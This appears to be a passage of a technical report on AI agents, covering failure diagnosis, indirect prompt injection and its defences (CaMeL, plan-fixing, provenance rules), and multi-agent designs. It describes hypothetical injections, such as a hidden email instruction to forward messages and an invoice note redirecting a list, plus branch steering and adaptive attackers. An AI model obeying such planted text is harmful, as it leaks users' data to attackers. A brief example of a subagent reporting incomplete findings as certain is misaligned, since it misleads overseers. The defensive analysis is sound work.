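Even when every label is accurate, a builder can misjudge which repair would help most. Suppose an agent reads the screen correctly in 80% of runs, plans correctly in 50% and acts correctly in 90%. If these errors are independent and success requires all three steps, the agent succeeds in 36% of runs.

| Part | Runs in which its error came first | Runs in which it made any error | Extra successes if it made none |
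|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| Brain | 40 | 50 | 36 |
| Action | 4 | 10 | 4 |

With perfect perception, only 9 of the 20 runs labelled as perception failures would succeed, because the other 11 would fail later for another reason. Real errors aren't independent, and agents sometimes recover, so the difference between the number of labelled runs and the number a repair would save could be larger or smaller. A label records where an error appeared, so finding out what would have prevented the failure requires changing one thing and running the task again.

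Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 requests as short, explicit instructions and left the tasks and apps unchanged. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, leaving 39 failures, and Qwen3-VL-Flash's rose from 23 to 46. This supports their diagnosis that agents often misunderstand what older people ask for. But AutoGLM's successes also rose from 5 to 9 on the 18 requests that were already clear, so part of the gain may come from shorter wording or chance.

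The ideal test of planning would give the agent a perfect plan. In the invoice task, someone who knows the site would write out the steps, including opening the second page and checking that the agent has read all 31 rows. If the agent still failed, it would need more than a better plan. A test of grounding would have the model name its target, such as "Next page", and have software supply the exact position. Running the task with each kind of help, and then with both, would show whether the two problems are separate.

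Tran and colleagues tested a weaker form of the first experiment. They had agents do the same tasks in different phone apps, and success fell from 38.7% in the apps of an established benchmark to 27.3% in new ones. To find out whether planning was the problem, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write sub-goals for each task from the instruction alone. The sub-goals raised success by 3.2 percentage points in five groups of apps, including maps and contacts, and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five, which included calendars and notes.

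This seems to conflict with Gemini's own labels, under which most failures were planning failures. However, the sub-goals were generic and may have been incomplete or wrong. A plan for an unfamiliar app also has to include where to find the app's functions, which a writer who has never opened the app can't supply. The experiment therefore shows that a generic plan isn't enough, but not how much a perfect one would help.

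Their comparison of 13 agents includes something close to the grounding experiment. In two of the agents, one with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the planner and the other with GPT-5.1, a separate model chose the coordinates. On tasks taken from the established benchmark, adding the separate model raised GPT-5.1's success rate in new apps from 41.8% to 50.6% and Gemini's from 52.1% to 61.0%. On newly written tasks in the same apps, GPT-5.1's rate rose by less than a point and Gemini's fell by about four points. The separate model was imperfect, so these results don't show how much perfect grounding would add.

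Some experiments described earlier came closer to perfect help. Exact box positions did not help GPT-4o in Sokoban, while the true state of a puzzle helped one pair of agents a lot. But even perfect help for one part can also help another. A perfect plan for the invoices would include the number of pages, two, which the agent was supposed to learn through perception.

An experiment can also show that a failure doesn't come from any single subtask. He and colleagues trained a model on simple phone tasks, then combined tasks it could do reliably, such as reading an alarm's label and setting the title of a calendar event. It rarely succeeded on 42 of the 253 combinations, averaging 9.2%. In the alarm task, it found the right alarm but typed the event's name into the alarm and never opened the calendar. Further training on 200 other combinations raised success on the 42 to 40.8% when their steps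 were unrelated, and to 60.1% when each step depended on the one before. The model could already do every step but hadn't learned to carry a result from one to the next.

The easiest fix for the invoice run may lie outside perception, brain and action. The harness could compare the screenshots before and after each click and add a line to the feedback when nothing has changed. The click would still miss, but the model would have a clear reason to try again before emailing finance.

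## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

The failures described so far were accidents, but an outsider can also cause one deliberately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the reader to forward a month of internal messages. A user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, and the agent forwards the messages. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim.

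The harness joins the user's request, the tool descriptions and the text of a web page into one sequence of tokens in the model's context window. A diagram of perception, brain and action hides this weakness by showing the request and the contents of the environment arriving by separate routes. Markers usually show where each part came from, but they are tokens too, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat one part as a command and another as information. In the invoice run, a customer could add a note to an invoice asking the agent to send the list to a different address, and the agent might do so.

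In that case perception worked, since the note was on the page, and the email tool did what the model requested. More accurate perception or clicking wouldn't help. Defences are instead meant to restore the boundary between the user's instructions and everything else.

### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from the user or developer over those in a tool result. *AgentDojo* (2024), a common test of this, simulates an office, a chat service, a bank and a travel agency, with 70 tools, 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as obtaining a security code.

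*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) applied such training to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On AgentDojo's easiest tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 4.24% to zero, and the share of user tasks the model completed while under attack rose slightly, from 24.85% to 28.18%. But a model that fails nearly three quarters of its tasks may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions, so a low attack rate is weak evidence that it can tell the user's instructions from the attacker's. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also describes a flaw in AgentDojo. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text replaces the bill's contents, so the agent can't finish the task even if it ignores the attack.

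Current commercial models do much better on harder tests. The security company Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and kept 1,804 that worked against many models. According to Anthropic, attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Even 0.1% isn't negligible, because if that rate held in practice, about one in a thousand agents that received a malicious email would follow its instructions.

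These rates also depend on which attacks the testers use. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. The September system card reports 4.8% for the same model on Gray Swan's test, probably because Anthropic had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

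An attacker who adapts is more dangerous than a fixed list. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones:

| Model, with reasoning on | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with extra detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
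| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% |

The detectors inspect each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model on the fixed list, but it did worse than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on this test. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the target so well or get 200 tries. Its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

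Training therefore makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule one out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve the problem. The other defences set limits in the harness, which still apply if the model follows the hidden instructions.

### A planner with tools and a reader without

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) traces one such defence to a design that Willison proposed in 2023. That design uses two models, or two instances of the same one. The planner receives the user's request and has the tools, but never receives text from outside. The reader receives the outside text, but has no tools and can only return data.

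In the invoice example, the planner opens the list of unpaid invoices and has the harness pass the page to the reader and ask which rows are over €500. The reader returns the invoice numbers and amounts, and the planner arranges the email. If the reader follows a note that says to send the list elsewhere, the list isn't sent, because the reader can't send anything.

The reader can still return false data. A planted note might lead it to leave out an invoice, and finance would then receive an incomplete list, even though the right agent sent it to the right address. If the reader returns free text and the planner reads it, the answer can also carry the planted instruction to the planner. The harness therefore has to restrict what the reader returns. An invoice number in a fixed format leaves no room for a command, but a customer's name might. The alternative is to store the answer and let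 the planner pass it along without seeing it.

These restrictions rule out some tasks. Suppose the user writes, "Find out why Marlow Print hasn't paid and sort it out." The reason is somewhere in the correspondence, and the planner needs it to choose what to do. The builder could let the reader pick a reason from a list, such as "disputed", "never received" or "no reply", and prepare a response to each. But the agent would have no response for a reason that isn't on the list, such as the customer having paid the wrong company.

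### Fixing the plan before reading

Planning first can save model calls, and it can also protect the agent, because text it reads later can't add a step to the plan. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a trusted planner derives the permitted tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Another model then does the work, and a monitor blocks any call that isn't in the plan. *PlanGuard* (2026) similarly checks an agent's actions against a reference set from an isolated planner. In its test on the InjecAgent benchmark, none of the attacks succeeded.

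For the invoices, the plan might allow the agent to open the unpaid list, read every page and send one email to finance@example.com. A planted note then can't cause a second email, a payment or a change of recipient. The protection depends on how detailed the plan is. If the plan allowed one email without naming the recipient, the note could still make the agent send the list to someone else.

The plan also doesn't control what the email says. In the version with a monitor, the model that reads the note also writes the message, so the note could make it omit invoices or include the wrong ones. Planted text can also influence choices within the plan. If the plan says to email finance "nothing outstanding" when the list is empty, planted text might make the agent wrongly conclude that it is. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker can't create a new path but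 can push the agent down an existing one.

This defence has the usual weakness of a full plan, which can't depend on anything the agent learns on the way. The problem is more basic if the user says, "Do what finance asks in its latest email," because the user then wants text from an email to determine the agent's actions, which the defence exists to prevent. A plan could list a few requests that finance is likely to make, but it couldn't cover the rest. In much ordinary agent work, what the agent reads also determines what it does next. An agent that fixes software, for example, reads an error message to find out which file to open.

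### Tracking where data came from

A less rigid defence lets the agent decide as it goes but checks where the values it uses come from. In *ROPE* (2026), a model reads only the trusted request and sets a rule for where the value of each sensitive tool parameter may come from. In the invoice task, the "to" field might accept only an address from the user's request or the company's address book, while the body may contain data from the billing site. If the agent then tries to send the list to an address it found in an invoice note, the harness blocks the email.

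This permits a task such as "send each late customer a reminder". Nobody knows the addresses when the task starts, so a fixed plan can't list them, but a rule can require each address to come from the email field of that customer's record. The rule gives no protection if the attacker can edit that field. *ROPE* reports near-perfect security on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, with a much smaller loss of completed tasks than the best of eleven other defences.

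### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines these structural defences. The planner writes its whole plan as a program. For the invoices it might be:

```
page = list_invoices(status="unpaid")
rows = reader("Give number and amount of every invoice over €500", page)
send_email(to="finance@example.com",
           subject="Unpaid invoices over €500",
           body=rows)
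```

An interpreter runs the program and stores the reader's answer in `rows`, so the planner never receives it. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from. Before it sends the email, it can check a policy, such as one that allows customer data to go only to people with permission to read it.

Like the open-loop plan for this task, the program misses the second page of the list. The planner never receives the first page, so it would have to learn about page numbers from the tool's description. For this reason, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output, as Debenedetti and colleagues had done.

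*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results as showing that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while task performance stayed comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues later tested CaMeL with five models in a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, running 949 attacks on each model in each set-up.

| Model | Tasks completed with no attack and no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
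|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a low rate even without CaMeL, but it also failed most of its ordinary tasks, so the low rate probably reflects limited capability more than resistance to attacks.

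The remaining 0.2% came from messages between agents. One agent pasted outside data into its instructions to another, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version, multi-CaMeL, that sends instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it.

To measure how much the defenses reduce performance when there are no attacks, they used 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. These drops are much larger than "comparable" performance suggests, perhaps because more of these tasks depend on what the agent finds. Most failures happened because the agent committed to a plan before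 it had any data. In some, an agent couldn't get data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued with that data.

Adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would reduce the number of tasks completed without any measured gain in security, because no attack in the benchmark succeeded without it. Its benefit would be protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, since Dziemian and colleagues' competition produced successful attacks on every leading model they tested. CaMeL's guarantee also has a known flaw, because its interpreter can label a value as trusted even when untrusted data determined which branch of the program set it.

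### Do people notice?

If a step falls outside the plan, the harness can ask the user to approve it, as it can before any irreversible action. That works only if people can tell when an agent has been misled. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people, most of whom used language models frequently or every day. Each worked through three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report or booking travel, with an AI agent that the researchers had compromised. Five of the nine attacks targeted what the agent perceived, three its memory and one its tools.

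Participants saw one of three warnings: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards they answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual, and "unsure" counted as noticing. The rates of noticing were 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. With the notice, only 2.7% could correctly describe the attack.

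Li and colleagues report the group sizes inconsistently, as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. They also count 85 of the 303 people (28%) as having noticed an attack, a higher share than in any single group, presumably because each person had three chances. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would report something odd about an agent that was working properly. Even if the 28% figure is right, most people missed all three attacks.

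Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI output, but those who rated themselves as vigilant noticed no more attacks than the others. The medical task had the highest severity rating, but participants noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Li and colleagues also argue that technical experts are easier to fool. The differences are in that direction but small. With the notice, for example, the detection rate was 6.8% for experts and 9.6% for others.

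Many people who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert trusted the agent more afterwards, apparently because they took the warning as a sign of a well-built system. The alert also requires software that can recognise suspicious output, and a harness that could do so reliably could block that output instead.

The alert helped most where checking was easy. In the web search task, the share who noticed rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert, but in the email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. An approval request for the invoice email could be closer to the easy case if it showed the recipient's address and that the address came from a note on an invoice. A user can check those details in a few seconds, but checking the list itself would mean going through all 31 invoices.

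## Dividing the loop among several agents

The defence that separates a planner from a reader uses two model instances where an ordinary agent uses one. Builders also divide work among agents for reasons other than security. Rijo points out in *Agent team* (2026) that a single agent has one context window, one line of reasoning and one set of permissions. It is therefore poorly suited to work that is very broad or that several agents could do at once.

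In a multi-agent system, several model instances, each with its own loop and context window, exchange messages or share files. An instance is one running conversation with a model, so two instances can use the same model.

### One locus of reasoning or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) defines a single-agent system as one with a single locus of reasoning, meaning that one model instance controls all perception, planning and action in one sequential loop. Such a system can use any number of tools and check its own work. An agent that writes a note about its last failure and tries again, as in Reflexion, is still a single agent because the criticism feeds back into the same sequence of decisions.

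They write an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). The letters mean different things here than in the equations for the loop. Suppose the company in the invoice example has four subsidiaries, each with its own billing site, and the user wants the unpaid invoices over €500 from all of them.

- **A** is the set of agents, for example one for each site. If A has only one member, the system is a single agent.
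- **E** is the environment the agents share, here the four sites and the mail server.
- **C** is the communication pattern, which specifies who can send messages to whom.
- **Ω** (omega) is the orchestration rule. It determines how the system combines the agents' results, whether one agent can overrule another, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work stops.

Each agent in A has a model, a set of possible tool calls, a memory and a function that picks the next action from the history so far. The notation has no separate symbol for perception. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents communicate, keeps the three-part scheme of brain, perception and action for every agent. The two descriptions are compatible, but the three-part version makes it easier to explain what a message is.

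### A message is an action and an observation

A message is an action for its sender and a perception for its recipient, so one agent's A at step t becomes part of another agent's O at a later step. Each agent is therefore part of the environment of every agent that receives its messages.

The loop doesn't have to change for this to work, but a message is a different kind of evidence from a web page. A model wrote it, and it may mix what the sender observed with what the sender concluded. An agent that receives the message "No other unpaid invoices" usually can't tell whether the sender read all 31 rows or missed when clicking "Next page" and mistook the first page for the second.

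Earlier multi-agent systems, which didn't use language models, had stricter message formats. Yan and colleagues describe languages with a fixed set of message types, such as "inform", "request" and "propose", which software could interpret exactly. The small vocabularies of these languages made them unsuitable for open-ended tasks. Agents built on language models can discuss anything because they write ordinary sentences, but this format doesn't reliably distinguish a report from an order.

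A hostile note on an invoice could pass from a website into one agent's report and from there to the agent that sends email. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts a header on each report from a subagent. According to Anthropic, the header is a notice that instructions and claims of approval inside the report carry no authority from the user. The harness also scans reports for text that imitates its own system messages and adds a backslash so that it reads as ordinary text. The scan doesn't detect whether the content is malicious, so protection still depends mostly on the permission checks on tool calls.

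### A whole loop for each subtask

The simplest division gives each agent its own complete loop of perception, brain and action. For example, four agents each take one billing site, open the invoice list, set the filter, read every page and report what they found. The job takes about as long as the slowest site takes, instead of the total time for all four.

Copying works here because the subtasks barely depend on one another. Suppose the user had instead asked for customers who owe more than €500 in total, and one customer owes €300 at each of two subsidiaries. Each agent would correctly omit that customer based on its own figures, but the combined list would be wrong. The agents would have to report every unpaid invoice, and whoever adds up the amounts would apply the threshold.

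In Claude Code's agent teams, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the user's main session becomes the lead, which creates tasks, starts other sessions as "teammates" and combines their results. Each teammate is a complete Claude Code session that loads the project's instructions and tools. It gets a starting prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation. Teammates can write to one another, and the user can write to any of them. When a teammate finishes, it sends the lead its final answer.

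Each agent receives messages in a mailbox file on the user's computer, and the harness reports a message as sent only if it managed to write to the recipient's mailbox. As with the mail server in the invoice run, this confirms only that the message was delivered.

Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates and five or six tasks for each. It also warns that the lead sometimes decides the team has finished before it has. In the billing sites example, finance might then receive three lists instead of four. In November 2026 the feature was still experimental and off by default, and teammates couldn't start teams of their own.

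A team can also work without a lead. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic) describes 16 Claude instances that wrote a C compiler in Rust. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the resulting 100,000 lines of code can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. Each agent ran in its own isolated container and worked on a shared Git repository. A simple script restarted each agent whenever it stopped. Some agents specialised, for example in documentation or code quality (InfoQ, 2026), so copies of the same loop can do different work.

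### One loop split by function

Builders can instead divide a single loop so that each agent does one part of every step. For the invoices, there might be a reader, a planner, an operator and a checker. At step 3, with the first page of unpaid invoices on the screen, they could exchange the following:

| Role | What it receives | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The screenshot | "Unpaid invoices, rows 1–25 of 31. Four are over €500", with their numbers and amounts |
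| Planner | The user's request, the progress so far and the reader's message | "Keep these four. Go to the next page." |
| Operator | The planner's instruction and the screenshot | A click on "Next page" |
| Checker | The instruction and the screenshots before and after the click | "The page has not changed. The click probably missed." |

A checker that only compares two screenshots has a good chance of catching the missed click that ruined the failed run described earlier. But the split creates a new way to fail. If the reader leaves out "of 31", the planner has no reason to look for another page. The split also requires more model calls, since four per step make 20 for a run in which a single agent needed five.

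Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile-Agent-v2*, built a system of this type to operate phones. They thought a single agent lost its way because its input grew into a long mixture of screenshots and text. Their design has three agents, a perception module and a small memory. Slightly simplified, one round looks like this:

```
P(t)  = perception(S(t))
TP(t) = planning agent(request, O(t−1), TP(t−1), F(t−1))
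O(t)  = decision agent(request, TP(t), F(t−1), R(t−1), S(t), P(t))
F(t)  = decision agent(request, F(t−1), S(t), P(t))
R(t)  = reflection agent(request, F(t), O(t), S(t), P(t), S(t+1), P(t+1))
```

S is the screenshot, and P is the list of texts and icons that recognition software finds in it, with their coordinates. TP, the task progress, is a short note on the subtasks completed so far. O is the operation, such as a tap or a swipe. F, the "focus content", consists of facts from earlier screens that the task will need again. R is the verdict on the last operation.

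The formulas show which inputs each agent lacks. The planning agent never receives a screenshot, so Wang and colleagues could run it on GPT-4, a text-only model. The only screen the decision agent receives is the current one, so in the invoice run it would lose the first four invoices when it moved to the second page unless it had saved them in F. Only the reflection agent can compare the screens before and after an operation.

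The reflection agent classifies each operation as erroneous, ineffective or correct. An operation is erroneous if it led to an unrelated page, and the phone then goes back. It is ineffective if nothing changed, for example because the tap landed beside an icon. Otherwise it is correct. Only correct operations enter the history, which keeps the planning agent's notes free of dead ends, but the planning agent can't see from them which operations have already failed.

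The name "planning agent" is slightly misleading, because this agent summarises what has happened and the decision agent chooses what to do next. In the three-part scheme, the decision agent does much of the brain's planning, while the planning agent mostly maintains memory.

*Mobile-Agent-v2* ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which are now several generations old. Wang and colleagues added the perception module because models of that time recognised screens poorly. That reason has weakened as leading models have learned to find targets on their own. The reflection agent remains more relevant, because agents in the 2026 tests described earlier still often missed changes caused by their own actions.

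Builders can also split work by profession. MetaGPT (August 2023) gave its agents roles such as product manager and engineer and had them work like an assembly line, following standard procedures written into their prompts. These roles correspond to stages of a project rather than stages of the loop, so each role can contain a whole loop. An engineer agent, for example, still has to perceive, reason and act to read a specification and write code.

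### Loops inside loops

In a nested system, an orchestrator calls other agents as if they were tools. For one billing site, the main agent might write:

```
{
  "name": "run_subagent",
  "arguments": {
    "task": "List every unpaid invoice over €500 on the billing site.
             Give number, customer and amount, and the number of rows
             you read."
  }
}
```

The subagent takes four steps to open the list, set the filter, go to the second page and report six invoices. The main agent treats the whole search as one action and the report as its feedback. It then sends the email and finishes, so the two agents take seven steps in total, compared with five for the single agent. For one site, the division isn't worthwhile. With four sites, the main agent's context holds four short lists instead of all their pages, and the subagents can work at the same time.

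Claude Code's subagents follow this design. Each starts with an empty conversation and a task message from the main model, and returns only a final report. Subagents normally run in the background while the main conversation continues. By default, 20 can run at once, and they can start their own subagents up to three layers below the main conversation. A reviewer might start one verifier for every problem it finds. A definition file can limit a subagent's tools, so the builder could prevent the agent that reads the billing site from sending email, as in the planner-and-reader defence.

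*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate orchestrator, developed at Microsoft, that directs four workers. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them.

The Orchestrator keeps two written records. The task ledger holds the facts it has been given or has verified, the facts it still has to look up or derive, its educated guesses, and a plan that assigns steps to workers. Marking guesses as guesses lets the team use what the model remembers from training without treating it as established. The progress ledger holds the answers to five questions that the Orchestrator asks itself in every round:

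1. Has the team fully satisfied the request?
2. Is it repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should go next?
5. What should that agent do?

If the team repeats itself or makes no progress, a counter goes up. When the counter exceeds two, the Orchestrator works out what may have gone wrong, corrects the task ledger and writes a new plan. All agents then clear their contexts and start again. The team therefore works in an inner loop that follows the current plan and an outer loop that revises it. The counter puts a firm limit on how long the team can stay stuck, which was missing for the agent that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

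For the invoices, the Orchestrator might tell WebSurfer to filter the list, receive a screenshot and a description, and then tell it to open the second page. WebSurfer turns each request into a single action and reports the new state of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone support, where the person who knows what to do can't touch the computer. The arrangement is nested, but it comes close to a split by function, since the Orchestrator does most of the thinking and WebSurfer does most of the perceiving and acting. With its reading actions, WebSurfer can also answer a question about a whole document without the Orchestrator requesting every scroll.

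Microsoft built Magentic-One with a framework named AutoGen, which VentureBeat reports is in maintenance mode, with fixes but no investment in new features. The successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, includes the same kind of manager and ledger as its "magentic" pattern, and Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that the pattern was stable. Developers now supply their own specialists. Microsoft cautions in its documentation that nobody has tested how well the pattern performs outside the original design.

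### Who can write to whom

Kim and colleagues compare four communication patterns. A channel is a pair of agents that can exchange messages. The table gives the number of channels for the four billing agents, not including whoever collects their results, and the last column gives the number for ten workers.

| Pattern | Who exchanges messages | Channels, 4 workers | Channels, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
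| Independent | Each worker sends its result to an aggregator | 4 (one-way) | 10 (one-way) |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each worker | 4 | 10 |
| Decentralised | Every worker and every other worker | 6 | 45 |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each worker, plus some pairs of workers | 5 to 10 | 11 to 55 |

If every pair of agents is connected, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 channels. In Claude Code's agent teams, an agent has to send a separate message to each recipient, so one round in which four agents all inform one another takes 12 messages over six channels.

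Suppose one of the four billing sites lists its amounts in pounds. In the independent pattern, the aggregator joins the four lists without comparing them, and finance receives amounts in mixed currencies. In the centralised pattern, the orchestrator has all four lists, so it could notice the difference and send the agent back to convert the amounts. In the decentralised pattern, the agents read one another's lists and have to agree on a currency. In a hybrid, the orchestrator stays in charge, but some agents also communicate directly. For instance, two agents whose subsidiaries share customers might compare their lists.

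Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, such as sending a list, from coordination, such as deciding that somebody must convert it. In a centralised system, the orchestrator does nearly all the coordinating, so it can become a bottleneck. In a decentralised system, the agents have to use the same messages to share findings and decide what to do about them.

The documented systems fit these patterns only roughly. Magentic-One is centralised. Claude Code's subagents mostly are too, although named ones can message each other, while its agent teams are hybrid. *Mobile-Agent-v2* fits none of the four patterns, because its agents pass results along a fixed route. Microsoft's *Understand agent orchestration* has a separate "sequential" pattern, in which each agent's output goes to the next in a fixed order, though *Mobile-Agent-v2* adds a route back. Yan and colleagues instead divide architectures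 into flat, hierarchical, team, society and hybrid. They class MetaGPT as a team but ChatDev, which also imitates a software company with designers, coders and testers, as hierarchical, because its specialists work under senior managers.

These labels have begun to matter outside engineering. Rijo reports that the UK's data protection regulator, in a call for evidence of October 2026, separates subagents, which work for an orchestrator and may share its session, from agent teams, whose members have separate contexts, tools or permissions and can talk to each other and the user. Both are multi-agent systems by Kim's test. Having a separate context doesn't distinguish the two in Claude Code, because ordinary subagents have one too. It would be more useful for a regulator to ask who can talk to whom.

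### Shared files and task lists

Agents can also coordinate without messaging one another. Carlini's 16 agents had no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a folder named `current_tasks`, and the file acted as a lock. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the other agent had to choose a different task.

Claude Code's agent teams keep a shared task list. For the four billing sites it might read:

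| Task | Status | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List invoices, site A | Completed | |
| 2. List invoices, site B | In progress | |
| 3. List invoices, site C | In progress | |
| 4. List invoices, site D | Pending | |
| 5. Email the combined list to finance | Pending | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

A teammate that finishes a task can claim the next free one, and the harness locks the file during the claim so that two teammates can't take the same task. Nobody can claim task 5 until the other four are complete. This guards against the email being sent too early better than an instruction to wait, as long as the lead doesn't send the email itself.

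With a shared task list, ten agents need ten connections instead of the 45 required to link every pair. An agent that joins late can read what has happened, and the list survives when an agent's context is full. But the list is accurate only if the agents keep it up to date. Anthropic notes as a known limitation that teammates sometimes forget to mark a task as completed, which would leave the email waiting indefinitely even though all four lists exist.

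Claude Code delivers messages to a teammate automatically, so they are part of its perception. Opening a shared file is an action, so an agent won't know that the file has changed unless it checks. Agents can also overwrite each other's work. The documentation recommends giving each teammate its own set of files, which for the invoices would mean four separate lists that one agent combines at the end.

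### What a handoff loses

A handoff is the transfer of a task or its results from one agent to another. Microsoft uses the word only for a transfer of control after which the receiving agent continues alone. In either sense, the recipient usually gets a short text instead of the sender's full history. Kim and colleagues call the resulting disadvantage a "coordination tax". A single agent has its whole history in one place, apart from what the harness has trimmed, while several agents have to compress their histories into messages.

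The report can be much shorter than the page source. At the rate estimated earlier, the source for 31 invoice rows takes about 1,500 tokens, while six invoice numbers with customers and amounts take about 50. The report includes everything needed for the email, but if the user then asks which invoice is the oldest, the main agent can't answer because the report didn't include dates.

Information also gets lost on the way to the subagent, which receives only the task message. Suppose the user said at the start of the conversation that Marlow Print's invoice is in dispute and should stay off the list. If the main agent leaves this out of the task message, the subagent reports Marlow Print, which is correct given its instructions, and the main agent has to remember the exception itself.

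A handoff can also make a finding sound more certain than it is. A subagent might write in its reasoning that it read 25 rows and that the second page failed to load, but then report only "found four unpaid invoices over €500". That is accurate but leaves out the six missing rows. Asking for the number of rows read, as the tool call above does, is an easy precaution, because "25 of 31" in the report would show that some rows were not read.

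Two agents that receive the same observation may interpret it differently, as the separate planning and acting agents often did in the puzzle experiments described earlier.

Claude Code offers two ways to lose less information. A "fork" is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, so its context would include Marlow Print, and only its result goes back to the main conversation. Or the main agent can resume a finished subagent, which still has its full history, to get the missing dates. A subagent can also save all 31 rows to a file and send the six invoices with the file's name, so that the main agent opens the file only if it needs to.

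Magentic-One, by contrast, deliberately clears every agent's context after making a new plan. This removes useful information as well as confused reasoning, so the Orchestrator has to record what the team has learned in the task ledger. If WebSurfer discovered that the site uses "Open" instead of "Unpaid" and the Orchestrator didn't record it, the team might have to discover it again.

### Hard cases

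**One model with two role prompts.** Suppose the harness tells a model "You are the planner" and, once it has written a plan, tells it in the same conversation "Now you are the checker". By Kim's test this is one agent despite the two job titles, because there is one context and one loop. If the harness instead opens a new conversation for the checker and copies only the plan into it, there are two agents, even though both use the same model.

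*Mobile-Agent-v2* is harder to classify. Its agents take turns in what looks like a single loop, and only the decision agent operates the phone. But several model instances control that loop, so the system isn't a single agent by Kim's definition. The planning agent also has a small loop of its own if messages count as actions and observations, since in every round it receives the latest operation, updates its note and passes the note on. The reflection agent keeps no memory of its previous verdicts, so it behaves much like a tool that the harness runs after each operation. It is reasonable to call the system multi-agent, but whether it has three agents or two is debatable.

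**Agents without a language model.** Fourney and colleagues count ComputerTerminal among Magentic-One's agents, although it only runs the code or commands it receives. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), which builds on Magentic-One, confirms that it is the only member of the team without a language model. Under this report's definitions it is a tool, so Magentic-One has four agents. Microsoft's 2026 example of the pattern likewise has no terminal agent and includes a code interpreter among the coder's tools.

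**Models used as tools.** The recognition software in *Mobile-Agent-v2* includes a model that describes icons. Jedi, the small model that helped o3 find targets on the screen, takes a description and returns a position. Each returns one result and stops, with no goal to pursue and no choice of what to do next, so both are tools rather than agents. The reader in the prompt-injection defence is also a tool if it only extracts invoice numbers. If the builder let it decide which pages to open, it would become a subagent.

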